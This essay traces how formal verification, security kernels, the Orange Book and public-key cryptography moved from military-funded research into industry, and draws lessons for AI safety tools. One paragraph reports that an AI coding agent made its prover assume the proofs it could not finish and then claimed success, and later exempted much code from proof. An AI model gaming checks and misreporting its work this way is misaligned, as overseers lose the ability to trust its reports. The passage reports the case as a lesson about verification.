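# How formal verification and public-key cryptography reached industry, and what that implies for AI safety tools

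## Background: machine-checked proof, public-key ciphers and the steps from research to product

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive machine checking, that a computer system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one public and one private, to encrypt or sign data. Both fields took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. Governments paid for much of the early work, and both fields took decades to become routine in industry. Web browsers now use public-key cryptography whenever they open a secure connection. Formal verification has spread less widely, but the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of American military software, lists verified code in the Firefox browser, Amazon's cloud and a British air traffic control system. This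 history interests people who build AI safety tools, which are software and methods for testing, monitoring, understanding or constraining AI systems during development and use.

### Proving something about a program

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it on chosen inputs. Testing can expose a fault but can seldom rule one out, because nobody can try every input, whereas a proof covers them all. The National Academies point out that deployed software often fails in code that was tested, but not in the particular way that triggers the defect.

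Two papers from the late 1960s set the pattern for proving programs correct. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a statement to each connection in a program's flowchart and showed how to prove that the statement is true whenever the program reaches that connection. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted the method to program text. Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and together they specify what the program should do.

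Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the numbers are whole and non-negative. The sign ":=" means "takes the value".

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r starts at 17 and falls to 12, 7 and then 2, while q climbs from 0 to 3. The loop stops there because y is greater than r. Hoare's precondition is "true", so the program may start from any values. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y.

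The proof uses an equation that stays true throughout the loop, x = r + y × q. Programmers now call such a statement an invariant. At the start r equals x and q is zero, so the equation holds. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds one to q. Since (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q, the equation holds after a pass if it held before, and so it holds after any number of passes. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, which gives the other half of the postcondition. Hoare's formal version takes 12 lines, each following from an axiom, a lemma or earlier lines, and Hoare admitted that it was "excessively tedious".

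### What the proof leaves open

If y = 0, the program loops forever, because each pass subtracts nothing and the test y ≤ r is always true. The proof is still valid, because P{Q}R guarantees a result only if the program finishes. Floyd had already described how to prove that a program finishes, by finding a quantity that every step lowers and that cannot keep falling forever. If the precondition requires y to be greater than zero, r is such a quantity, and the program must halt.

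The postcondition does not require x and y to keep their original values, so a program that sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 would satisfy it on every input without dividing anything. Hoare called the property a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

Such gaps persist. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification. They assembled 182 examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where the English description and the formal specification disagreed, and all 182 passed verification. Their remedy uses one language model to translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another to compare the two English texts. Across four formal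 languages, this method scored 88 to 93 percent, averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, against 80 to 84 percent for a single model that saw the request and the specification together. The first limitation listed in *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked repairs to real software, is that no formal guarantee can connect a specification to an intention expressed in ordinary language.

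*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a bug that proofs missed because nobody had specified the property it violated. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI coding agents write security software and prove properties of it. In the part that implements SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the session keys. Every proof still succeeded, because the proofs for that part covered only run-time errors such as overflow. The opening handshake also worked, but the first encrypted packet failed when the software was tested against OpenSSH, an independently written implementation, and this revealed the bug.

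A proof also rests on assumptions about everything beneath the program. Hoare's proof holds only if the machine's arithmetic obeys the axioms, and Hoare noted that when a number grows too large, one computer may stop, another may stick at the maximum and a third may wrap round to zero. Philipp's proofs concern source code, so a fault in the unverified compiler that turns it into machine code could still make the program wrong. The proofs also don't cover timing, and a program that computes the right answer can still leak a secret key through how long it takes.

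Finally, the proof may be about a description of the system rather than the program that runs. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, gives only this kind of design proof. Its theorems are about the specification. An AI assistant wrote the code, and there is no formal proof that the code follows the specification, which a code proof would have to show.

### The tools

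Few people would write proofs like Hoare's by hand for a large program. The tools that replaced handwritten proofs differ in how much work they require and how much they establish. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), which describes a military project to build vehicles that resist hacking, ranks the tools on both.

Proof assistants require more work from the user than other verification tools do. The user writes a formal definition of the program, the theorem and the steps of the proof, many of which are calls to small automatic procedures called tactics. The assistant checks each step and either accepts the proof or shows what remains to be proved. This work lets the user prove that a program does everything its specification requires. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit at around 100,000 lines and said that users needed doctorate-level expertise.

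To use a model checker, the user supplies a model of the system and a property it should have, but doesn't have to write a proof. The checker either finds that no reachable state breaks the property or returns a sequence of steps leading to one that does.

A static analyser needs only the code, and returns a list of suspected faults of certain kinds, such as places where the program might follow an invalid pointer. No procedure can correctly detect most of these kinds of fault in every possible program, so an analyser will raise false alarms, miss real faults, or do both.

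Dafny and SPARK (the language of Philipp's project) fall between proof assistants and static analysers. Programmers write preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code, and automatic solvers attempt the proofs. Floyd foresaw this arrangement in 1967, with the programmer labelling the entrances and one point in each innermost loop and a machine working out the rest.

### The problem of sharing keys

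In conventional encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so one must get it to the other before they can communicate privately. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford, wrote in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that this was usually done by courier or registered mail. That worked for people who had prepared in advance, but it was impractical for two companies that had never dealt with each other and wanted to start negotiating. It also became harder as networks grew, because a network of 1,000 users contains 499,500 pairs, each of which might need its own key.

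Public-key cryptography lets people exchange encrypted messages without first meeting to share a secret key. Each user generates two matching keys, puts one in a public directory and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can read it. The scheme depends on the private key being infeasible to calculate from the public one.

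The same idea can replace a handwritten signature. The owner of a private key uses it to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Diffie and Hellman had commercial disputes in mind. A dishonest stockbroker might forge a client's orders to cover unauthorised trades, or a client might disown a real order that had lost money. A digital signature protects both the broker and the client, because the broker can check the client's signature but cannot produce it.

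### Safety, security and finished products

Fisher and colleagues explain that engineers have traditionally assumed, for safety, that parts fail at random and independently, but for security they must assume an intelligent adversary who can steer the system into its failure modes. A rare fault may therefore be acceptable in a system that faces only accidents, but become a serious risk when attackers search for it. The Internet Worm of 1988, for example, exploited a flaw in fingerd, a service that copied incoming text into a limited space in memory without checking its length. According to the National Academies, the flaw rarely caused more than a mysterious crash in ordinary use, but a skilled attacker could exploit it.

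The distinction affects who will pay for proof. Industries that build safety-critical software have some idea what a failure costs, and they already spend heavily on certification, so they could put part of that money into verification instead. The cost of a security flaw is much harder to estimate.

A research result also needs more work before it becomes a product. Researchers may need to show only once that a method works, but customers expect features, documentation and someone to fix faults. Six of the eight verified systems that Fisher and colleagues compared were research prototypes. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line, but they wrote that the design of a full public-key cryptosystem was "still largely open".

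### The public bodies

Tim Carstens and David Forscey, in Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, trace official interest in verification to the 1970s, when defence planners saw that military power would depend on computers and wanted more assurance than human judgement could give. Five organisations recur in the history of the two fields:

- ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research for the US Department of Defense. It became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" joined the name.
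- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own.
- GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, is its British counterpart.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for civilian research, mostly at American universities.
- The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets technical standards. Since 1988 its name has been the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

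### Four steps from research to routine use

The passage from idea to everyday practice divides into four steps, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What it means | Evidence that dates it |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | Somebody pays for the research | Contract and grant numbers, acknowledgements, budgets |
| Matured | People other than the inventors can apply it to problems of realistic size | Released tools, full-size case studies, finished standards |
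| First used | A product on sale or a service in operation depends on it | Release records, certificates, engineers' own accounts |
| Routinely used | Most organisations that it suits use it as a matter of course | Surveys, market shares, measurements of use |

Program proof had funding by 1967, when Floyd acknowledged an ARPA contract in a footnote. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged an NSF grant in 1976. Maturity is harder to date. Hoare predicted in 1969 that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques were available, and the National Academies date the start of industrial use to the late 1980s. Classified work is also hard to date because it may not become public until long after it was done.

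Samuel Redwine and William Riddle made an early attempt to measure such delays in 1985, and formal verification was one of their cases. According to Pfleeger's *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1998), they divided the process into six phases, from basic research to popularisation. Technologies took 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17, to go from a formulated concept to the point where they could be popularised. Pfleeger thought their definition of a technology was too loose because it included standards and regulations as well as tools. She also objected to measuring adoption against all software developers when a method may suit only some of them. That second objection matters a good deal for verification, so "routine use" in the table refers to use among the organisations that a method suits.

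The National Academies chart the path from research to product differently, in a diagram that links university and industrial research to new kinds of product that grew into billion-dollar industries. Revenue is easier to trace than engineers' working habits, but it is a poor guide to how widely engineers use a method inside products sold under other names.

The steps need not come in order. Pfleeger lists five ways a technology reaches its users: personal contact, published reports, convenient packaging, promotion by an existing supplier, and a rule that requires it. A rule can force people to use a technology before they know how well it works. Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical systems when, in Pfleeger's judgement, there was little evidence of how much they helped.

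### Why AI safety tools enter the story

AI safety tools range from collections of test questions to software that watches an AI agent's actions and blocks some of them. Like sellers of verification, their makers find it hard to demonstrate the benefit to a manager with a release date, because it consists largely of failures that never happen. Fisher and colleagues also observe that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. A wait of 17 years would be little use to companies that release new models every few months, so it matters which routes into industry were quick and why.

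Formal verification can itself serve as an AI safety tool. Philipp treated the coding agents as unreliable and relied on the prover to check their work. Early in the project, an agent that could not finish some proofs told the prover to assume the missing facts, then reported success. Human review caught this, and the agent's instructions now forbid it, but the agent went on to exempt many pieces of code from proof. Some code needs exemptions, so Philipp could not ban them, and people still have to check each one.

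## How the US military paid for the first proof tools

American defence agencies began paying for program proof because they wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Early computers ran one program at a time, and an agency could lock the whole machine in a vault. Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s with much help from ARPA research funding, let many people work at once from terminals in other rooms or buildings. Their programs and data now shared the same memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of military computer security, traces the first clear statement of the problem to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the NSA told a computing conference that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". Some products on the market stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it,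 and Peters thought preventing both was equally important for secret data.

Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two Air Force users who wanted multilevel security, meaning one machine that holds data at several secrecy levels and serves people with different clearances. The Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers but sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. It wanted to handle those missions on mainframes that people without clearances also used. A data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to build models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

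*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) reported the findings of a task force that ARPA organised in October 1967 under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The task force concluded that existing technology could not protect secrets on a machine open to users without security clearance, and that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to have the necessary controls. The report was classified until October 1975, so most of industry could not read it. Major Roger Schell of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division complained that it listed problems and offered almost no solutions, and in February 1972 he commissioned another panel to find some.

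### The panel's arithmetic

According to that panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), "tiger teams", groups the government paid to break into its own computers, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. After one break-in, the user and manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 repairs. Another team then got in with less than a week's work. The panel estimated that someone who knew a typical system could find and exploit a flaw for under $3,000, and that repairing all the known flaws would raise the cost only to about $8,000.

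The panel also saw that a tiger team's failure to break into a system would show very little, since the team might have lacked skill or imagination. Schell and the panel therefore wanted proof that the system was secure.

To justify the expense, the panel estimated what the Air Force was losing by working around the problem. Some sites bought separate computers for secret and open work. Others ran secret jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the highest level of data on the machine. The panel added $5 million for physical security to annual data-processing costs of $342 million, attributed 40 percent of the total to the workarounds, and arrived at a loss of about $100 million a year.

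Forty percent of $347 million is $139 million, so the panel's figure makes sense only if the workarounds added 40 percent to what the computing would otherwise have cost. The underlying cost would then be $248 million and the excess $99 million. Elsewhere the panel does describe the 40 percent as a rough average increase per system, within a range from 10 to over 100 percent.

To reduce this loss, the panel proposed a six-year programme costing $8 million. That covered only a prototype of a secure system, including a version tailored to one Air Force customer. Three companion programmes, for equipment such as secure terminals, for stopgap fixes and for longer-range research, would have cost another $21.6 million. All four together would have cost less than four months of the estimated loss. But the Air Force would have saved nothing until it had replaced its machines, and redesigning an existing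 type of system from scratch would probably have cost more than $10 million each time.

### The security kernel

The panel's technical proposal came from Schell. Whenever a program tried to use data, a device or another program, a mechanism called the reference monitor would check the request against a list of what the program's user was allowed to do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough for people to analyse completely. Its software part is called the security kernel. In principle, a fault in the rest of the operating system, which runs on top of the kernel, cannot expose secrets.

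Anderson used Honeywell's GCOS III operating system to show what was wrong with existing designs. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off. All of the operating system therefore had to be trustworthy, and with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. By contrast, a demonstration kernel that the Air Force commissioned from MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, had about 1,000 instructions in 20 subroutines.

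A program that small seemed a realistic target for the methods Floyd and Hoare had just published. The panel wanted a proof that an abstract model of the system was secure, then a demonstration that the real system matched the model. It named program proving as one way to show the match. A small kernel also meant fewer people had to be trusted, because a hostile programmer could plant a secret entry point only in code they could reach.

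### No reading up, no writing down

A proof needs a specification, and nobody yet had an adequate mathematical definition of security. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the most influential one at MITRE, with Air Force money, between 1972 and 1976. Their model divides a system into subjects, which are users and the programs running for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a level, and the levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Two rules govern access:

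- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
- **No writing down.** A subject that can read one object while writing to another may do so only if the level of the object it writes to is at least as high as that of the object it reads.

The first rule had been enough for paper files, because officials trusted a person with Top Secret clearance not to copy secrets into an open file. A program deserves less trust because it may be a Trojan horse, which does its advertised job while secretly copying data somewhere it should not go. Checking every program for such tricks would be hopeless, but if no program can write down, a Trojan horse cannot copy the secrets it reads into a less classified file.

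Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem, which says that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change of state preserves the two rules and a third condition about individual permissions. The reasoning is the same as for the invariant in Hoare's division program, and it means a verifier doesn't have to consider every possible sequence of events.

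The Basic Security Theorem guarantees only what its definition of security covers. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level. Everyone can then read everything, yet no one is reading up or writing down, since only one level remains. McLean argued that one could prove the theorem for this system. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that there is disagreement about whether the example refutes the model, but it has the same form as the sorting program that satisfies its specification by returning an empty list.

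### Printers and locked files

Real systems could not follow the two rules everywhere. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing, has to handle documents of every level. To read a Top Secret document, it needs Top Secret status. It then may not write to the queue for a Secret or unclassified printer, so it can't print documents below Top Secret. The designers could build separate printing software for each level or exempt the spooler from the rule against writing down.

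They chose to exempt some programs, which they called "trusted subjects". Backup programs and network interfaces needed exemptions too. Each exemption added to the work of proof, which now had to cover the exempt program as well as the small kernel. Someone had to show that the program would never mix data of different levels, even under attack.

Other leaks broke neither rule. Suppose a Trojan horse has access to Top Secret files and an accomplice program has no clearance. Both can read an unclassified file, but only the accomplice can write to it. Like most shared systems, this one prevents one program from changing a file while another is reading it. At agreed moments, the Trojan horse either opens the file or leaves it alone, and the accomplice tries to write to it. A refusal stands for 1 and a success for 0, so the accomplice can receive secret information one bit at a time. The model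 doesn't rule out this leak because it counts files, but not their locks, as places to store information.

Computer scientists call such a path a covert channel. Some covert channels use timing instead, and one program passes information to another by varying how long it keeps the processor busy. Most covert channels carry information slowly. A 1976 analysis found that no general procedure could determine, for every protection system, whether it was free of leaks. Designers could also close many channels only by slowing the machine for everyone. A team building a kernel for IBM's System/370 computers settled for reducing the leaks to "acceptable bandwidths".

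### Who paid whom

The Air Force first paid MITRE and Case Western Reserve University for mathematical models, and MITRE for the demonstration kernel. The NSA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to design a Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS. MacKenzie and Pottinger date the start of PSOS to 1973, while Lipner, who worked at MITRE and sat on the Anderson panel, says the first NSA money came before the panel reported in 1972. Secrecy may partly explain the discrepancy, since researchers with NSA grants could not say publicly who funded them.

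Schell's largest undertaking was Project Guardian, which was meant to carry out the panel's plan in full. The aim was to rebuild the Multics operating system around a security kernel. MIT had developed Multics with ARPA funding and a strong emphasis on security. The Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell paid for the project, and MIT, Honeywell and MITRE did the work. Air Force headquarters never fully backed the project. According to Lipner, some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that the Air Force may also have seen no reason to pay for a problem that belonged to the whole Department of Defense. By 1976 the funding had collapsed, and the new Multics never got beyond early design.

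ARPA kept the field going. This was a little ironic, because the Anderson panel had complained that ARPA's projects pursued whatever interested the principal investigator. Stephen Walker, who had moved from the NSA to ARPA in 1974, arranged the money. By the late 1970s ARPA was paying all or part of the cost of four operating-system projects:

- KVM, at the System Development Corporation, added a security kernel to IBM's VM/370 system.
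- KSOS, at Ford Aerospace, aimed at a secure system compatible with Unix.
- SCOMP, at Honeywell, continued work on a communications computer from Project Guardian. It later went on sale and found few buyers.
- UCLA Data Secure Unix, at the University of California, Los Angeles, put a kernel beneath Unix on a small Digital Equipment computer.

Some of this work produced running software. In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, Walker reported in 1980 that the System Development Corporation had demonstrated a preliminary KVM the previous October, and that Ford, which had beaten a rival design from TRW, was due to deliver KSOS that autumn. But government contractors did the work, and even at Honeywell, which sold computers, the contracting division ran the project. According to Lipner, the Anderson report similarly assumed that the government would write a specification and capable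 suppliers would build to it, and hardly considered that the computer industry had many other customers to please.

### Four tools and the proofs they produced

The projects needed software to help with the proofs, and agencies interested in computer security paid for much of its development.

| Tool | Developed by | Use in the early security work |
|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore theorem prover | Robert Boyer at SRI and J Strother Moore at Xerox | Automating the proofs in SRI's projects |
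| Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM) | SRI | Specifying a system as layers of modules |
| Gypsy | Donald Good at the University of Texas at Austin | Proving properties of the program itself |
| Formal Development Methodology (FDM) | System Development Corporation | Writing and proving formal specifications |

SRI used its methods to write a 400-page specification of all of PSOS, and worked extensively on proving that the specification obeyed the security rules. It proved much less about the code. In 1980, seven years into the project, the team wrote that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because somebody might one day prove both the design and the code.

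The researchers at UCLA worked directly on the code and verified 35 to 40 percent of their kernel. They never finished, though they said they could have with enough resources.

Autodin II, a planned military data network for traffic at several secrecy levels, tested these ideas in a system that the military intended to use. In late 1976 the Department of Defense chose a team led by Western Union, which proposed a security kernel and formal verification, over a rival that would have added encryption to a network like ARPA's own. The call for bids had not properly defined "kernel" or specified what formal specification it required, and the meaning of "formal specification" ended up in court. The network eventually won security approval, two and a half years late. The trouble with verification contributed to the department's decision to cancel it in 1982, as did worries about its cost and whether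 it could survive an attack. The department then went back to the encryption plan.

Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, one of the contractors, later said that programmers on early projects of this kind could not understand the formal specifications, let alone prove anything about them. The company then hired mathematicians to write the specifications separately, but the programmers finished first and their code drifted from the design. The mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code, so their proof could hardly guide the design.

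One early project did finish a code proof when Good's group used Gypsy to verify the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of more than 4,000 lines. In 1987, specialists used that project as a benchmark and estimated that one person could verify perhaps two to six lines a day. At that rate, one person would need three to nine years to verify 4,000 lines, and eight to 23 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines, about the size of SCOMP's. The specialists also wrote that probably fewer than 200 people were qualified to do such work.

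### Did the NSA smother the tools?

In 1978 Walker moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he started a Computer Security Initiative and made verification its main technical investment. He later blamed the NSA for holding back the verification tools. "Without actually advancing the technology at all, they basically submerged it," he said in a 1993 interview that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote. During the 1980s the agency's computer security centre put Gypsy, HDM and FDM on a list of endorsed tools. Their developers then had to convert them to run on Multics, which the centre used, just as the rest of the computing world was moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsement also brought the tools under export control, which restricted who could see or use them.

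Walker knew the agency well, but he was not a neutral witness. He had argued with its officials about how openly the government should run computer security. He had also left government to found a security company, Trusted Information Systems (Yost 2012, *An Interview with Stephen Walker*). Still, the specific complaints are plausible. MacKenzie and Pottinger confirm that the conversions took "very considerable effort" and that some theorem provers counted as auxiliary military equipment under the export rules.

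The charge explains only part of the trouble, though. PSOS, the UCLA kernel and Autodin II had all run into difficulty before the NSA's centre existed, so its list cannot have caused their problems. Engineers who used the tools on SCOMP also found them slow and hard to use, and had to do much of the analysis by hand. The tools' developers might have fixed these faults if they had not been busy with Multics, but endorsement did not stop FDM from improving. After the failures that Weissman described, the System Development Corporation kept developing FDM, taught its programmers the notation and made its mathematicians review code. The company's work on a later network security project went considerably better.

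SRI's early proofs depended on the Boyer–Moore prover, but the NSA did not endorse it by name. The prover did not begin as a military project. In *The Edinburgh Pure Lisp Theorem Prover (PLTP)*, Moore traces many of its basic techniques to work that he and Boyer did in Edinburgh in 1972 and 1973. In August 1989 the two started a successor, ACL2. The ACL2 acknowledgements credit the Department of Defense, including ARPA and the Office of Naval Research, with making its development possible. The software company Franz lists the chip maker AMD among ACL2's users. According to the ACL2 website, this family of provers won the Association for Computing Machinery's Software System Award in 2005.

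So military money did not in itself cause the damage. The contrast between ACL2 and the endorsed tools fits Walker's view that the restrictions caused it, but this is weak evidence because the provers also differed in their design and in who maintained them. Moore was still working on ACL2 two decades after Edinburgh, and for several years he was solely responsible for its code.

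## Certification as a way to create demand: the Orange Book

Special-purpose military computer systems were a burden to own. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, one of the officials who tried to replace them, describes how manufacturers discontinued the hardware, the developers moved on, and knowledge of how the systems worked disappeared. In the late 1970s Walker changed the Department of Defense's strategy from commissioning secure systems to publishing graded criteria and testing commercial products against them. Lipner could not establish what changed Walker's mind.

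Ware (1987) describes the plan as a bargain in *Computer Security Policy Issues*. Computer companies would pay to develop secure software, and the government would test it for free. The government could then buy the secure products, and the companies could also sell them to everyone else.

Ware also listed questions that nobody had asked at the outset or the planners had treated as secondary. The answers to these four would hurt the programme: whether the government would let companies sell secure products abroad, whether products that suited the military would also suit businesses and civilian agencies, how long testing would take compared with a product's life on the market, and whether businesses faced the same threats as the military.

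### The NSA or the Bureau of Standards

Walker also had to find someone to do the grading. The NSA had the expertise, but it habitually told suppliers of communications equipment exactly what to build and kept the work secret. Walker wanted an open organisation that would persuade companies to build security into their normal products. Early in 1980 he began promoting a federal centre at the National Bureau of Standards, to be partly funded by the Department of Commerce.

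MacKenzie and Pottinger recount how Walker took this plan to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, that August. Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." He then calmed down, offered to support a centre inside the NSA, and accepted Walker's condition that it must not work like the communications side. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed the outline of the deal with Walker's boss, Assistant Secretary of Defense Gerald Dinneen.

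The centre opened in 1981 with Schell as deputy director, and in 1985 it became the National Computer Security Center. Its charter made it "a separate and unique entity within the NSA", but the NSA merged its computer and communications security work in 1985 and absorbed the centre's research and evaluation in 1990. Ware had originally favoured a single centre, because the job was so hard that the country needed all its experts in one place. By 1987 he thought it might have been unfair to ask an agency devoted to intelligence and defence to deal openly with ordinary businesses. He wanted the Bureau of Standards to do much more, and the Computer Security Act, which became law in January 1988, gave it a larger role.

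### Seven classes

In August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. A MITRE report had proposed letting developers choose from lists of requirements to suit each application. Schell, who knew military procurement, replied that purchasing officers could specify a purchase but could not compare competing technical designs. He said they needed a short ranking, so that they could look up the class that matched their risk and buy any product at or above it. Schell won, and the Orange Book modelled its class labels on bond ratings. It numbered the classes upwards within each lettered division, so that nobody could later add an easier class at the bottom.

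The classes differ in who controls access to data. Under discretionary access control, users decide who may see their files, while under mandatory access control, the system enforces clearances and secrecy levels regardless of users' wishes, as in the Bell–LaPadula model. The requirements below follow the official summary in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), and the examples come from a May 1982 draft that Schaefer quotes. Each class from C2 upwards adds to the one before it.

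| Class | Main requirements | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the class for products that fail evaluation | None |
| C1 | Discretionary access control | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and a record of security events | RACF and ACF2, security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data and mandatory access control | An older system such as GCOS, with security added |
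| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, mandatory control over the whole system, and attention to covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | A core small enough for complete analysis and testing, without code that security does not need | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design and a proof that it fits the security model | SCOMP, KVM and KSOS |

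The Orange Book expected vendors to start at C2 and work up to higher ratings. Its writers nicknamed B1 "training wheels" because it would introduce vendors to mandatory controls before the serious work at B2 and above.

### Why A1 required only a design proof

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had sketched a more demanding scheme in 1979. It had a level above design proof that required proof of the source code, and a further level that required analysis of the compiled program and verification of the hardware. Drafts of the Orange Book kept a class A2 for products with a code proof, but the published version omitted it. Schaefer explains that it made no sense to define a class beyond the state of the art, since it would have to be redefined if code proof ever became practical. Specialists then worked too slowly to prove the code of a full-sized kernel.

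Boyer and Moore, whose prover SRI had used, objected. In 1985 they wrote that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until someone had shown that the running program implemented that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote and checked the specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Department of Defense had published standards "authorizing this nonsense".

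Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS at SRI, defended proofs of a system's design. He argued that by the time anyone had proved a system down to the hardware, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead. A code proof was also irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so he thought the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design.

These positions can be reconciled because Neumann was asking where limited proof effort does the most good, while Boyer and Moore were asking what a certificate entitles a buyer to believe. A design proof may be the best use of the money even though it leaves the running program unproved. The warning about unrelated teams was sound, though, because the System Development Corporation's programmers and mathematicians had already drifted apart in this way.

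### A product under evaluation

IBM learned early that grades were hard to predict. The Orange Book's authors had named IBM's RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received a C1, the only one the centre ever awarded. Lipner recalls that RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted files. Schaefer blames the audit trail, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off. In both accounts, IBM was trying to keep its machines fast.

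Other vendors struggled with vague wording. Class C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Vendors and evaluators argued over whether this covered the channels through which running programs exchange messages, and over how far the controls should apply to operators in the machine room, who could simply pick up the printouts. The centre's online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. To illustrate the evaluators' outlook, Lipner quotes a 1988 entry that defines "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

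The authors could not settle these questions from memory, because they often disagreed about what they had meant. The evaluators therefore treated each ruling as a legal precedent. According to Schaefer, a ruling took weeks, months or even years, while the vendor waited to make a design decision that would be very expensive to reverse. Rulings also tended to add requirements, which became known as "criteria creep". The centre could have corrected the text, but its managers did not want to reopen it while they were persuading the rest of the Department of Defense to adopt it as a standard. That took until December 1985, and until then Schaefer had to defend criteria that he knew were flawed.

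The Orange Book required little design documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more, saying they could not understand the products without it. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did nothing to guide the programmers. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and vendors complained that they had less experience than the developers whose work they judged.

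By the time a product received its rating, the version on sale was several releases newer. The centre created a scheme for re-rating updated products, but during Schaefer's time there its staff could not agree how to apply the scheme at B2 or above. Some vendors abandoned their projects because the hardware had become obsolete during evaluation.

A product had to meet every requirement of its class, so a strong design could still receive a very low grade. Schaefer writes that KVM met A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification. But KVM ran several operating systems side by side, each with its own users, and its kernel could not identify which person was opening a file inside one of them. It therefore failed the C1 and C2 requirements on individual users and would have received a D.

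### SCOMP

Honeywell's SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor), which began as part of Project Guardian, was the first product to reach A1. Lipner's figures imply that it did so in 1984, while MacKenzie and Pottinger give 1985. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* describes it as a Honeywell minicomputer with an added security module that checked in hardware whether each access was allowed. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted programs outside it had about as many. Honeywell's engineers wrote a formal specification of the system's functions and verified that it obeyed the military's security rules.

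Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so Honeywell did no more formal work and aimed for B3.

Since A1 and B3 have the same functions and differ mainly in the formal specification and proof, this is close to an estimate of what verification alone was worth to customers. It was one company's guess, but few companies were better placed to make it. BAE Systems was still selling an updated version of SCOMP in 2014, and Lipner calls it the only survivor of the programme's high-assurance systems.

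### Digital's VAX security kernel

The Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. To keep outsiders from tampering with the code, its developers worked on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. They never finished the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but they were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Full field tests outside the company began in late 1989 and went very well, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

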